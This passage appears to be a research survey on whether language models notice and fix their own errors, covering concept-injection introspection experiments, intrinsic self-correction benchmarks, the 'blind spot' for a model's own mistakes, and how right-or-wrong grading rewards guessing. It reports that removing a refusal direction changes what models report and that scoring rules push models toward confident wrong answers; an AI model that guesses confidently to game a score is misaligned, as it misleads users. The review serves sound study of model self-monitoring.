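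A probe may also learn from something visible in the text, such as hesitant wording. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) show in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such cues can easily mislead researchers. They re-examined experiments in which a model had to predict labels derived from its own activations. In one experiment, the labels described how strongly a known fact competed with a contradictory statement in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B predicted one set of three labels correctly 48% of the time. A simple classifier reached 57% using only the names in the statement, as the network represents them before any processing. The model's success was therefore not evidence that it had inspected its own activations. A correctness probe needs a similar comparison with a classifier that reads only the question and answer.

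### A circuit for unfamiliar names

Some internal signals change what a model does. In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues traced a circuit that makes the model decline questions about unfamiliar people. Features that favour declining are active by default. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them, and the model answers. Otherwise they stay active and the model declines to answer.

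This circuit responds to whether the name is familiar, which only roughly indicates whether the model has learned the answer. If the name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the fact in question, the circuit can suppress the refusal anyway, and the model may then make up an answer. Such a circuit wouldn't help catch the error in 17 × 4 = 78, because nothing in the line is unfamiliar.

### Injected concepts

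Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can report on their own activations. He recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss a word such as "bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words to get a vector that represents the concept. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its network, added the vector to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected a thought and, if so, what it was about.

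Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. Success required the model to report an injection before mentioning the injected word, and then to identify the concept. This excludes cases where the model infers the injection from its own output, such as unexpected text about bread. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one. Injections also did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions.

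The failures show that one step in detecting an error can work while another fails. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected its words without leading to a correct report. Explaining the experiment to the model also mattered. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

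Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Detection was much more common than correct identification, and both depended heavily on the layer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) followed up by testing 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B.

| Model | Detected the injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
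| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1, best setting | | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, by layer | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, by layer | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, weak injection | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, weak injection, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The absence of false alarms is impressive, but the samples for the two largest open models are small. A model with a true false-alarm rate of almost 10% would have about a 5% chance of producing none in 30 trials.

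Lederman and Mahowald also found that injection made the models more likely to say yes to similar questions. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. In one setting where it reported injections in itself clearly more often, it still claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. They conclude that detection is real at some layers because correct reports there were still more frequent than any of these false claims.

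### Noticing without naming

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

Three further experiments support this. The first replaced the model's initial "Ok." with the injected word, which gave it a visible hint. This raised Qwen's rate of correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. The second stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Detection barely changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. The third measured when the guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the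 answer, while right ones came as late as the 43rd word on average, depending on the layer.

Some evidence suggests that models also have access to the content. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model identified "programming" in 99.7% of the trials in which researchers had injected it. But the model also chose "programming" in 43% of trials with other concepts, and it rarely identified "cats" or "bread". The result for "love" is better evidence, because the model chose it about eight times as often when researchers had injected it as when they had not. Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes the model more likely to mention it, whether or not the model recognises it.

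The Gemma study found separate mechanisms for detecting an injected concept and naming it. One set of features, called gates, promotes the answer "no" by default. An injection activates many other features, each of which responds to disturbances in a particular direction, and together they suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the gates to their usual activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also tested naming alone by making the model begin its answer by saying that it had detected a thought. Restoring the gates then reduced its success rate much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%.

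This resembles the circuit for unfamiliar names, since in both cases the network gives a default response unless evidence overrides it. The gates mostly develop during post-training. Before post-training, Gemma's answers reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, false alarms disappeared only after developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

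The default can also suppress correct reports. On trials where the models in Lederman and Mahowald's study answered no, their middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as without an injection, but later layers reversed this. In the Gemma study, removing a direction in the activations that makes the model refuse requests raised detection roughly sixfold but also introduced false alarms. If one reasoning step in twenty were wrong, a checker with the same detection and false-alarm rates would be mistaken in about two thirds of its alarms. A vector the researchers trained for the purpose did better, raising detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts with no false alarms.

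Making a model more likely to report an injected concept does not always make its reports more accurate. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injected concepts into models that can process images. With one prompt, a model reported no injections until the researchers added an extra vector to its activations. It then correctly reported the concept as a thought in 38.7% of trials. With another prompt, the same vector mainly produced false alarms, at a rate of 83%. The first prompt seems to have blocked a report that the model could have made, but the vector could not supply missing information.

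### From disturbances to reasoning errors

Singh and colleagues question whether any of this is self-monitoring. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection on these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The models may therefore be responding to anything unusual, whatever its source. The Gemma results show that the detection mechanism is more than a general bias towards saying yes, but they don't rule out a general anomaly detector.

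A general alarm would help catch errors even if it didn't count as introspection, but it could miss reasoning errors, which need not be unusual. An injected "bread" conflicts with everything else in a conversation about neural networks, so the network can detect the conflict without identifying what should have been there. If a model writes 17 × 4 = 78, the number 78 fits well into the calculation, and often the only thing wrong with it is that the correct product is 68. To detect the error, the network has to compute 68 or find some other conflict, such as a failed divisibility test. The experimenters also told the models that there might be an injection and asked directly about it, while a model solving a problem has to determine when to check without such a prompt.

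Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles an ordinary error. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the word's concept into the model's activations from before the word appeared, it answered that the word was intended. The model evidently compared the word with its earlier internal state.

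Comparing the text with the network's earlier activations could catch some arithmetic errors. If the network gave 68 a probability of 0.9 but sampling drew 78, the text would not match those activations. This may be one reason models can recover from errors that researchers insert. But if the network itself computed 78, the activations would match the text, and the comparison would find no error.

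## Self-correction without outside feedback

If a model doesn't correct an error as it writes, a user can still ask it to review its answer. In intrinsic self-correction, the model revises its answer using only the question, its first attempt and the request to review it, with no outside information about whether that attempt was right.

Many procedures called self-correction use outside information. A coding assistant has such information when it reads a failed test before rewriting a program, or when it looks up a fact. Even a user's message "418 is wrong, try again" counts, because it settles whether the answer should change, which is often the hardest thing to decide. "Check your answer" adds no information about whether the answer is right, as long as the user would have sent the same message after a right answer.

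### When a second look helps

Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $c$ the share of wrong answers that a review repairs, and $d$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

$$\text{gain}=(1-a)\,c-a\,d$$

Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right, then reviews them all, correcting 20% of the wrong ones and spoiling 3% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it corrects 20 of the 100 wrong ones and spoils 27 of the 900 right ones. Accuracy falls by 0.7 percentage points, even though the model is almost seven times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

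The review helps only if $d$ is below $c(1-a)/a$. For a review that repairs 20% of wrong answers, the limits are:

| Accuracy of first answers | Highest damage rate before the review does harm |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 20% |
| 70% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

A more accurate model has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil, so self-correction improves its accuracy only if it spoils a smaller share of those right answers. If its remaining errors are also harder to find, $c$ falls and the limit on that share drops further.

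Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, break both rates down. A model first flags some answers for revision and then rewrites them. Let $t$ be the share of wrong answers it flags and $r$ the share of those that it fixes, so that $c=tr$. Let $f$ be the share of right answers it flags and $s$ the share of those that it spoils, so that $d=fs$. The revision pays off if

$$\frac{t}{f}>\frac{a\,s}{(1-a)\,r}$$

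The checker in the first section was four times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, but it lowered the score from 90 to 89. With $r=1$ and $s=0.5$, that ratio would have had to be above 4.5 to raise the score.

### How known answers inflated early results

In 2023 several methods seemed to show that models could improve their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that two of these methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used the known answers to decide when to stop. The model tried again only if its first answer was wrong. It could therefore never replace a right answer with a wrong one, so its score could only stay the same or rise.

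Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without this help. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. Besides the school problems in GSM8K, they used multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts.

| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed, with known answers | Reviewed twice, without them |
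| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The gains with known answers could arise without any analysis of the errors. CommonsenseQA offers five options, so four remain once a wrong first choice is ruled out. Picking two of these at random, one after the other, would find the right one half the time. This would bring GPT-3.5 to 87.9% accuracy, not far below the 89.7% it achieved by reviewing its answers.

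Without access to the known answers, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the school problems. When it did change an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. It changed many more answers on CommonsenseQA, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the request for a review pushed it towards another option, since the wrong options often look relevant too. They tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised a score above that of the first answer.

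The wording of the first prompt also matters. In the original experiments with the Self-Refine method, scores on a writing task with required words rose from 44.0 to 67.0 after several revisions. But the revision instructions described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before any revision, and the same revision procedure lowered the score to 75.1.

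One round of review also takes three calls to the model, and those calls could instead produce three separate answers. On the school problems, a vote among three answers, without review, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%.

In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), Kaya Stechly and colleagues compared GPT-4's criticism of its own answers with feedback from a program that never accepts a wrong solution. They gave GPT-4 100 graph-colouring problems, in which linked points must have different colours. It solved about 16 at the first attempt. When it criticised and revised its own colourings, it solved almost none, partly because it saw conflicts that didn't exist and changed correct colourings. When the program checked the colourings instead, GPT-4 solved around 40.

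GPT-4 did about as well when the program reported only that a colouring was wrong as when it listed the conflicts. The program therefore helped mainly by detecting when GPT-4 had produced a correct colouring and stopping there.

### Where reviews help

Later results are more mixed. *CorrectBench*, a 2025 benchmark, found that correction methods helped, especially on harder reasoning, but added little for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. A single answer with a chain of thought was often competitive and took less computation. The benchmark also covers methods that use outside information or extra training, so only some of its results concern intrinsic correction.

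In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) chose tasks on which they expected a second look to help, and tested five models on them without outside feedback. The clearest case was SAT, in which a solver must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula. Every model improved on SAT, and reviews removed about two thirds of the errors on average.

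Stav and colleagues also counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Dividing the first count by the number of wrong first answers, and the second by the number of right first answers, gives the two rates in the formula. In the table, BBEH is a set of hard reasoning questions and HLE is a set of expert questions, both with multiple-choice answers here.

| Model and test | First answers right | Repair rate | Damage rate | Highest harmless damage rate | Change in points |
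| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 76% | 73% | 0% | 24% | +18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, SAT | 61% | 57% | 0.7% | 37% | +22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35% | 20% | 38% | 36% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84% | 25% | 3.5% | 4.8% | +1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11% | 12% | 77% | 100% | +2.5 |

On SAT, the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one, as one would expect if they could check the answer against the formula. On the BBEH questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro did so with only 3.5%, but because 84% of its first answers were right, these losses cancelled most of its gains from correcting wrong answers.

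The last row shows that a model's score can rise without the model finding its errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right HLE answers to wrong ones, but it had so few right answers to lose that its score still rose slightly, by less than the study could distinguish from chance. This looks more like answering again than correcting. In Codenames, a word-association game, the same model changed its clue on about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

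Stav and colleagues also found that, within BBEH, reviews helped more on tasks whose answers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). They did not compare reviews with a vote among several answers, so the extra computation alone may account for part of the gains.

### Answers that a program could not read

Some apparent gains do not come from better answers. In most of these tests, a program extracts the final answer from the model's text. If the model runs out of tokens before it states the answer, or puts it in the wrong form, the program marks the response wrong. A review gives the model another chance to state the answer in the required form.

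Chen and colleagues split the change in accuracy accordingly:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}}=\Delta_{\text{content}}+\Delta_{\text{recovered}}+\Delta_{\text{lost}}$$

The content part covers cases where the program could read both answers, so a change in the score means the model changed its answer. The recovered part covers right answers that became readable only after the review, and the lost part covers right answers that became unreadable. The researchers applied this breakdown to 29 combinations of model and test, with models of 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. In the table, the format column is the sum of the recovered and lost parts.

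| Model and test | Total change in points | Content | Format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 9B, general knowledge (MMLU) | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, mathematics (MATH) | +8.5 | +0.5 | +8.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B, general knowledge (MMLU) | +4.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, trivia (TriviaQA) | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, school science (ARC) | −2.3 | −5.3 | +3.0 |

Most of the large gains came almost entirely from formatting. Trivia was an exception, with a small but real improvement. The two smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, often changed their answers, but mostly for the worse. Larger models rarely changed a readable answer on the same tests.

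Formatting can also make a model appear to lose accuracy after a review. With the researchers' original prompts, models wrote long reviews and often ran out of tokens before answering, and Qwen3.5 2B seemed to lose 5.3 points on MMLU. With shorter reviews, clearer examples and more tokens, it seemed to gain 8.0. The part of the change due to formatting went from −5.7 to +10.3 points. Some of the losses that Huang and colleagues reported could have a similar cause, although they had added format instructions to make the answers easier to extract.

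When a model's first answer is unreadable, its second may correct the content as well as the format. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the models' original reasoning and forced them to add a readable answer. Across the eight combinations with the most unreadable answers, this typically removed 71% of the difference between the total change and the content estimate. Qwen3.5 9B's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3, still well above the content estimate of 0.7. The remainder may be real correction, or the forced ending may have prompted a slightly better answer.

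The researchers also tried a method published by Loka Li and colleagues that tells the model to keep its answer if it is confident. GPT-3.5 had improved from 74.9% to 77.1% with this method, but Qwen3.5 9B dropped from 89.5% to 85.5%, partly because the method asks for the answer between double hash signs, which Qwen also uses for its headings.

Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, gained up to 27.5 points in total but did not improve in content. This result is only suggestive, because 22% to 49% of their first answers were unreadable and the content estimate excludes them. The headline scores of Stav and colleagues do not separate content from format either. Their SAT results are probably the most reliable, because there is a good reason a model could check its answers there.

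### The same error from another speaker

A low repair rate could mean that a model doesn't know enough to recognise its errors, or that it knows enough but fails to use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025, since revised) separates these explanations by showing a model the same error in two places. In one condition, a user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, and the model responds. In the other, the wrong answer appears in the model's own response, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there.

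If a model gets the right answer in the first condition, it has the knowledge to correct the error. Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of this ability that disappears when the error is the model's own:

$$B=1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's response}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A (with the wrong answer C), 1,313 school problems with an inserted error, and 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that language models really made. Fourteen models that are not reasoning models had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Their average accuracies were:

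| Where the error appears | Trivial questions | School problems | Harder problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| In the model's response | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the model's response, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| In the model's response, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

On the trivial questions, the share of errors that models corrected in their own responses ranged from 0.4% for Qwen3-14B, with reasoning mode off, to 97.6% for Llama 4 Scout. Claude Sonnet 4 had an average blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models had small blind spots or none, which is consistent with DeepSeek-R1's recovery from inserted errors.

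The blind spot is a ratio, not the share of errors that a model leaves uncorrected. Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 89% on the harder problems, but it corrected only 18% of the errors even when they came from the user.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. In ordinary text, the word often comes just before someone reconsiders, so a model trained to continue text is likely to reconsider too, even though "Wait" doesn't identify the error. It may also reconsider after a right answer. Every text in the benchmark contains an error, so these results measure the repair rate but not the damage rate. A model that is right 95% of the time could lose accuracy from an automatic "Wait" if it changed enough right answers to wrong ones.

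### Few corrections to learn from

Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training. People who write example answers usually write them without mistakes, and people who rate answers prefer them that way. The resulting training data contains many responses to other people's mistakes, but few in which the writer makes a mistake and then corrects it.

Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "However" in eight collections of training examples. In five ordinary collections, the median example contained none of them, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because reasoning examples are much longer and "However" doesn't always introduce a correction. But it would be hard for a model to learn self-correction from examples that contain almost no sign of it.

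Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning examples, more than 98% of them not about mathematics. The average blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the school problems, the model now corrected 36.3% of the errors in its own response, up from 1.9%. A small part of the drop in its blind spot on these problems came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors (55.6%, down from 65.2%). Measured against its original rate of correcting the user's errors, its blind spot fell from 97% to 44%, not to the reported 35%.

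Examples on other subjects improved correction in mathematics, so they probably taught a general habit of self-correction. This fits Tsui's explanation, but the training may also have helped in other ways, such as by making the model more likely to reason at length before answering. Reinforcement learning on final answers can also produce a habit of self-correction, as the next section explains.

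### A direction for the speaker's role

Tsui also looked for the difference in the network's activations. For each school problem, Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of the error in both conditions and subtracted one set from the other. The average difference is a direction that represents whether the error is in the user's turn or the model's. Subtracting this direction from the activations when the error is in the model's own response should make the network process the error more as it would a user's.

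This partly worked. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, and to 31.4% when Tsui applied the change more strongly. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. The direction from the school problems also helped on the other two sets, which suggests that it isn't specific to one kind of error. At the highest strength, the model occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before correcting itself, as if its own text were a message from someone else.

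The experiment doesn't show that the model recognises its own writing, because the error's position changes along with the speaker. An error in the user's message comes before the model's turn, so the model gets a fresh start, while an error in its own response comes in the middle or at the end of that turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate speaker from position and so makes claims only about the conversational role. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so there must be at least one other way to trigger a correction.

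### Errors that the models really made

All of these results concern errors that Tsui or someone else gave to a model. Tsui also collected errors that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the source.

This is the main reason not to read the 64.5% as the share of everyday errors that a model could correct. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65.2% of the errors inserted in school problems when the errors came from a user, but only 9.9% of its own errors from one collection of mathematics solutions. Harder problems explain some of that drop, but leaving out the two hardest sets of problems in that collection raised the three models' results only to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

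Tsui treats the figures as a lower limit on how often a model had the knowledge to catch its own error. A model that corrects an error must have had that knowledge, but one that fails to may have had it too. For example, the small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied accepted wrong answers to sums that they could do correctly themselves.

Even so, presenting the solution as someone else's was not enough to get the model to correct most of these errors. A model that has misunderstood a problem will often misunderstand it again on a second reading, whoever seems to have written the solution. Disguising a model's work as someone else's is therefore likely to help it correct some of its slips but few of its misunderstandings. The evidence comes from small models that do not reason at length, and larger ones may find more of their own errors this way.

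### Error propagation through attention

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation of why knowledge might go unused. They describe generation as a chain of internal states. A matrix $J_t$ gives the effect of a small change in one state on the next, and multiplying these matrices gives the effect over $T$ steps:

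$$F_T=J_T\cdots J_2J_1$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ of $F_T$ is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If $\rho$ is below one, a disturbance dies away as $F_T$ is applied repeatedly. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho$ is at least one, because its own errors then persist and shape everything that follows. They report $\rho$ values of 1.22 and 1.31 for two ordinary models, and 0.74 and 0.81 for two reasoning models.

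The argument doesn't support this conclusion. It treats a user's error as tokens in the text and a model's own error as a disturbance in the internal states. But in Tsui's experiment the researcher inserted both errors as tokens with the same wording, so this difference can't explain the result. A disturbance that persists could also make an error easier to detect, and one that fades could remove the evidence.

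The paper's account of "Wait" is also flawed. It claims that a word triggers correction if its relative effect on the internal state is greater than $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, but the derivation first arrives at the opposite condition, that the effect must be smaller, and then reverses it. The paper acknowledges that the threshold is meaningless when $\rho$ is one or more, which is where it locates the blind spot. To reproduce the effect of "Wait", it sets $\rho$ to 0.95, a value at which its own theory predicts no blind spot. An early error could plausibly bias later attention, but this paper is not good evidence that it does.

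### Deeper errors in stronger models

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, proposes that whether a model can correct an error depends on the kind of error. On this view, weaker models make many shallow errors, such as arithmetic slips, which they can fix by working through the problem again. Stronger models make fewer errors, but a larger share come from misreading the problem or choosing the wrong approach, and these remain when the model tries again.

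Li gave three models 500 of the more complicated GSM8K problems and asked each to review the answers it had got wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Recognised as wrong | Corrected after one review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% |

The strongest model, DeepSeek, corrected the smallest share of its errors, but that share is only 5 of 30 errors. Its margin of error runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. When Li asked the models to classify their own errors, GPT-3.5 labelled 62% of its errors as calculation slips, and DeepSeek labelled 22%. However, a model that can't find an error is unlikely to classify it reliably. Claude 3 Haiku is also a counterexample to the idea that deeper errors are harder to correct, since it put 63%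 of its errors in the deeper categories and still corrected the largest share.

Claude's results show again that recognising an error and correcting it are separate. It labelled only a tenth of its wrong answers as wrong, yet it corrected almost three tenths when Li asked it to check and correct them. It may simply have solved some problems again and got them right. GPT-3.5's high recognition rate is hard to interpret because Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that rejected every answer would score 100%.

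The hypothesis is still plausible. Zhou and colleagues tested many more models and found that verifiers reject a smaller share of wrong answers when those answers come from a strong model than when they come from a weak one. The hypothesis is also compatible with the other explanations, since a model may lack the knowledge to recognise a deep error, while a prompt to look again may be enough for it to catch a shallow one.

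Under the gain formula, a strong model can spoil a smaller share of its right answers than a weak one before it loses accuracy, even if both repair the same share of their errors. DeepSeek repaired five errors and had 470 right answers, so spoiling five of those, or about 1%, would have cancelled the benefit. GPT-3.5 repaired 45 errors and could have spoiled 13% of its right answers before it lost accuracy. Li did not ask the models to review their right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the three would have ended up with a better score.

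## What training rewards and how correction can be trained

Tsui's explanation of the blind spot, that post-training examples contain few corrections, is one version of a broader argument about training:

1. Training makes a model do more of whatever earns a good score.
2. In pretraining, a continuation scores well if it is likely, whether or not it is true.
3. In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, an answer scores well if its final result is right, however the model reached it.
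4. Neither score depends on whether the model checked its work.
5. Training therefore does not teach models to check carefully.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. An exam that marks only final answers still rewards a student who checks, because checking turns some wrong answers into right ones. The claim that training produces whatever scores well also needs qualifying. Training can only reinforce behaviour the model already shows at least occasionally, and the reward does not favour either of two behaviours that score equally well.

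### Errors from predicting text

Likely continuations are often true. The most common continuation of "17 × 4 =" in ordinary text is 68, so pretraining favours the right product. A likely continuation may be false when the training text offers no pattern to learn, as with the birthday of someone who rarely appears in it.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining would lead to hallucinations, by which they mean plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence, even if the training text contained none. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

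Their proof turns the language model into a checker. The checker accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible false statements. Half of the test statements are true and half are random falsehoods. If the checker misjudges a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of them, the chance that the model generates a falsehood is

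$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and how often they occur in real text. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its predictions just by rescaling them.

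Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the checker rejects them all, including the right one. It misjudges half of the test and $\delta$ is zero, so the model's error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, almost the same.

For facts without a pattern, a pretrained model's minimum error rate is roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

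The checker in the bound has to reject random falsehoods, which are usually easier to reject than a model's own errors, so the bound does not show how many of its own errors a model could detect. One-off facts also do not explain a slip in multiplication. Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to a model that is badly suited to the task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one.

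### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A pretrained model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", and post-training could teach it to. Kalai and colleagues think that common benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so even a wild guess scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

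They propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, while a right answer earns 1 and an abstention 0. Answering is then worthwhile if

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)\,t$. Expanding both sides and cancelling $-pt$ leaves $p>t$, so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds $t$.

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
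| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The grading rule also determines whether a model gains from detecting an error it can't repair. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a checker flags ten of the wrong answers and four of the right ones. If the model replaces all 14 with "I don't know", its accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. But if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0, its score rises from 20 to 46.

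Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried something similar on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced both the errors and the accuracy of every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved the score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

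Stating the rule was not enough by itself. Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but that without the second answer all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, so it would have scored higher by never answering. The models may have kept a habit of guessing or overestimated their chances of being right. Post-training can contribute to overestimation. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

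### Replies to the guessing argument

Some researchers think the problem is more fundamental than grading. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with a computable standard of truth on every input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. Both positions can hold if Xu and colleagues' definition counts an abstention as a disagreement with the truth, since a model could then avoid falsehoods by abstaining often and still not agree with the truth on every input.

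Human preferences may be a more direct cause of confident answers than benchmarks are. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, and reward models trained on these ratings also score confident answers higher. Those scores change the language model's weights during training, whereas benchmarks affect the model only through developers' decisions.

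It is uncertain how strongly benchmarks influence those decisions. On the same factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini later, so at least one developer was willing to accept slightly lower accuracy for fewer errors. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the work in the 2025 paper he co-wrote "entirely theoretical". The later experiment shows that accuracy scores would count against a useful method, but it doesn't show how often developers have rejected one for that reason.

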